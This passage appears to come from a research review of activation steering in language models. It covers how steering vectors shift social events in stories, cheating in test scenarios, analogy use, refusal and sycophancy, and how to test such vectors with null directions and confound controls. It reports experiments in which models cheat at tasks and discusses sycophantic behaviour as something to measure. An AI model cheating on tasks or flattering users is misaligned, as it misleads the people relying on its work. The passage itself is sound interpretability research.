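| Social events, OLMo-3.1-32B (strength 16) | +17.1 | −24.4 | +20.7 | −3.6 |
| Social events, Gemma-4-31B (strength 8) | −11.7 | −13.9 | +1.1 | −12.8 |
| Cheating by setting a variable, Gemma-2-2B | +18 | −22 | +20 | −2 |
| Cheating by copying an answer, Gemma-2-2B | −38 | −46 | +4 | −42 |

In Gemma-4-31B, the labelling model flagged 22 of 30 stories as degenerate when the researchers added the vector and 29 of 30 when they subtracted it. At higher strengths, no story contained any events, so every story counted as having no social events. A researcher who tried only subtraction could have reported this as successful control.

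The two cheating results come from the same vector. In one scenario it seems to raise or lower cheating depending on its sign, but in the other both signs reduce cheating. When the two signs' effects have a large common part, the result needs another explanation besides the direction's supposed meaning. A large common part doesn't prove that steering damaged the model, though, because a rate near zero can't fall much further.

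### When reading and steering disagree

Dahiya and Blondin also estimated a "duplication direction" that separates repeated names from names that appear for the first time. Accuracy fell from 31.7% to 29.0% when they subtracted this direction once, and to 23.0% when they subtracted four times as much. If this information had made the early model prefer the repeated name, removing it should have raised accuracy. A shuffled-label direction, an orthogonal one and five random ones left accuracy almost unchanged.

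The controls suggest that the direction affects the answer, but in the opposite way to what was expected. Perhaps the model was already using the information to limit its error. The researchers estimated the direction from the same 300 prompts they tested it on, which could make it look better at separating the names but seems unlikely to reverse the effect of removing it.

*Emotion steering moves cheat* reports a different kind of disagreement. Probes on the last prompt token predicted cheating with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 when the training and test data covered the same 17 combinations of scenario and steering, but only 0.49 to 0.52 when tested on a combination held out of training. The probes had apparently learned to recognise each combination and its usual rate of cheating, much as a probe can learn to recognise datasets.

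The author then trained other probes on the model's responses and subtracted two of their directions while the model wrote. Cheating did not fall consistently. Subtracting one of the directions produced no average change in cheating across three conditions according to one AI judge, and a 9-point drop according to another, mostly because of a single condition. The judges agreed only moderately on what counted as cheating, so the experiment could have missed a 20-point effect in any one condition.

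The post concludes that adding vectors changes cheating but subtracting probe directions does not. Subtraction itself doesn't seem to be the problem, because subtracting another vector, computed from stories about AI agents acting with and without permission, lowered cheating from 65% to 20% in one scenario. The vectors that worked also came from stories instead of probes, and the author applied them at a different layer. Adding and subtracting every vector at the same layer would help show which of these differences matters.

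Steering results can also differ between models whose probes perform about equally well. Jung and colleagues' probes for the next social event had an average precision of 0.673 in Gemma and 0.679 in OLMo, both far above the score for constant guesses, but only OLMo responded to steering as intended.

Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, found a similar gap between base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Xu computed an "analogy vector" as the difference in activations between prompts that ask for an explanation by analogy and prompts that ask for a technical one. The vector steered the tuned Gemma-2 models but had no useful effect at any layer of the base models. Xu concludes that the analogy direction exists in the base models but doesn't yet drive behaviour.

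That conclusion needs more evidence, because subtracting the average activations for any two different sets of prompts gives a vector. The Gemma base models also follow instructions poorly, as Xu acknowledges, so their explanations might score badly with any vector.

### Steering through words

A vector can also change behaviour by making certain words more likely. This is easiest to see after the last layer, where the model multiplies the activation by an output matrix U to get a score for each token. Ignoring the normalisation that comes just before this step,

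U(h + αw) = Uh + αUw

The term αUw is the same in every context, so the vector only raises some tokens' scores and lowers others'. That can be enough to change a behaviour. If the vector makes "Sorry" more likely as the first word, the model will probably refuse more often, because it continues from what it has already written. The residual stream is a running total, so a vector added at an earlier layer also has this direct effect on token scores unless later layers cancel it.

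Xu's analogy vector passed the usual controls. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, it raised the overall score from 3.22 to 3.94 out of 5, while random vectors of equal length left the score at about 3.22. Subtracting the analogy vector made analogies worse on prompts that normally invite them. But at twice the normal strength, the original vector made the model repeat "imagine" 37 to 40 times.

The vector's component along the output direction for "Imagine" was about 10% of its length, compared with 1.7% for a typical random vector in 3,584 dimensions. Xu removed the components along "imagine" and related words, which cut the repetitions by 92% in Gemma and 75% in Llama.

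The cleaned and original vectors worked about equally well at normal strength, so steering didn't depend on the words Xu removed. Xu takes the small change in length, at most 5%, as a sign that the vector is mostly about meaning. This is weaker evidence, because a component of about 10% was enough to cause the loop. At still higher strengths, the cleaned vector could also make the output collapse into other words, such as "okay" and "picture".

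Word associations can even be used to build a behaviour vector. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) gave a model clues for a word-guessing game, such as "money, finance, teller, account" for "bank" and "money, finance, bonds, reserve" for "treasury". The difference between the average activations after the two kinds of list steers the model from one word towards the other.

They used the same method for behaviours. Their refusal vector contrasts clues for "refusal" with clues for "comply", "explain" and "roleplay", and their honesty vector contrasts "honest" with "sycophantic", "hedge" and "sidestep". No text in either set shows a model refusing a request or correcting a user. In Llama-3.1-8B, they compared the vectors with contrastive activation addition, the multiple-choice method of Panickssery and colleagues. An AI judge scored the target behaviour from 0 to 2.

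| Vector | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests | Correction of misleading claims | Disagreement with reasonable opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.36 | 0.58 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Word clues | 1.66 | 0.28 | 1.54 | 0.30 |

The word-clue vectors had stronger effects where the behaviour was appropriate than where it wasn't. Wang and colleagues call these behavioural results preliminary. If they hold up, a vector can make a model refuse without coming from examples of refusal, and its success doesn't show that it contains more than the word's associations.

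The clue vectors do more than favour certain tokens, however. Wang and colleagues tried steering between single words using only the difference between the words' input embeddings. On sentences that already suggested the target word, this method scored 0.43 on average, compared with 1.28 for the clue vectors, and it made the text much less fluent. The middle layers seem to combine the clues into something more general than the words themselves. The embedding baseline is rather weak, though, because the input embeddings were added at a middle layer, where they may not mean the same thing.

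### Designing a steering test

To test whether a sycophancy vector contains more than length and praise words, a researcher should split the prompts into three groups, one for estimating the vector, one for choosing the layer and strength, and one for the final test. Xu split 1,000 concepts this way, into groups of 600, 100 and 300. Every null direction should go through the same search for a layer and strength, because the best of many settings can look good by chance, as Noël's scrambled directions did.

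One null direction is not enough. If b of m null directions have an effect at least as large as the real vector's, a simple p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(m + 1)

With one null direction, the p-value can't fall below 0.5, however many texts the model writes. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 null directions. Dahiya and Blondin used 200 control sets in a related experiment that replaced the outputs of a set of attention heads. They matched each control set to the chosen heads on six properties, including where the heads attend and how large their outputs are. In the official model, replacing the chosen heads improved the score by 1.092, while the controls' effects ranged from −0.023 to 0.056. In a separately trained model, the chosen heads' effect was 0.319 and the best control's was 0.316, so a control that resembles the real intervention can have nearly the same effect.

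The score should not depend on the trait's vocabulary. Counting words such as "imagine" would give Xu's looping text an excellent score for analogies. Xu's main score is instead the harmonic mean of ratings for analogy quality, fluency and following the instruction:

3 / (1/a + 1/f + 1/i)

The harmonic mean of ratings of 5, 1 and 1 is 1.4, although their ordinary average is 2.3. For sycophancy, the researcher could count how often the model accepts a user's wrong sum, which it can do without using any words of praise. The judge should not know which vector produced a reply.

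The researcher should add and subtract the vector at several strengths and record the side effects at each one. In OLMo, adding the social direction at strength 16 also lowered the share of events that change a character's mind (by 7.0 points) and the share that change the story's physical world (by 9.8 points). An event can have several labels, so a rise in social events didn't force these shares down. At strength 32, the average number of events per story fell from 9.1 to 6.6 while the number of social events rose from 3.7 to 4.8, so the social share didn't rise only because other events were lost. For sycophancy, the most important side effects are reply length and agreement with true statements, which Buchan's vector also reduced.

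Testing a vector on unrelated tasks shows whether it has effects where it shouldn't. In the cheating project, the permission vector didn't affect a harmless task at any strength. Xu's analogy vector, however, also increased analogies in creative writing where none were requested. Xu presents this as evidence that the vector does more than simplify the text, but it also shows that the effect isn't limited to explanations.

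The researcher should also compare the sycophancy vector with vectors for its most likely confounds, such as a length direction and a word-clue vector for "sycophantic". If steering with the sycophancy vector has a larger effect on how often the model accepts wrong sums, with no greater loss of fluency, the vector probably contains something the others lack. The researcher could also subtract the sycophancy vector's components along the confound vectors and steer with what remains.

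Researchers should measure confounds in the output even when the steering vector is orthogonal to the confounds' directions. In the cheating project, the permission vector was exactly orthogonal to the calm vector, but steering with it still moved the activations of the resulting responses by 3.4 units along calm for every 7.2 along permission. Similarly, a sycophancy vector orthogonal to a length direction could still make replies longer.
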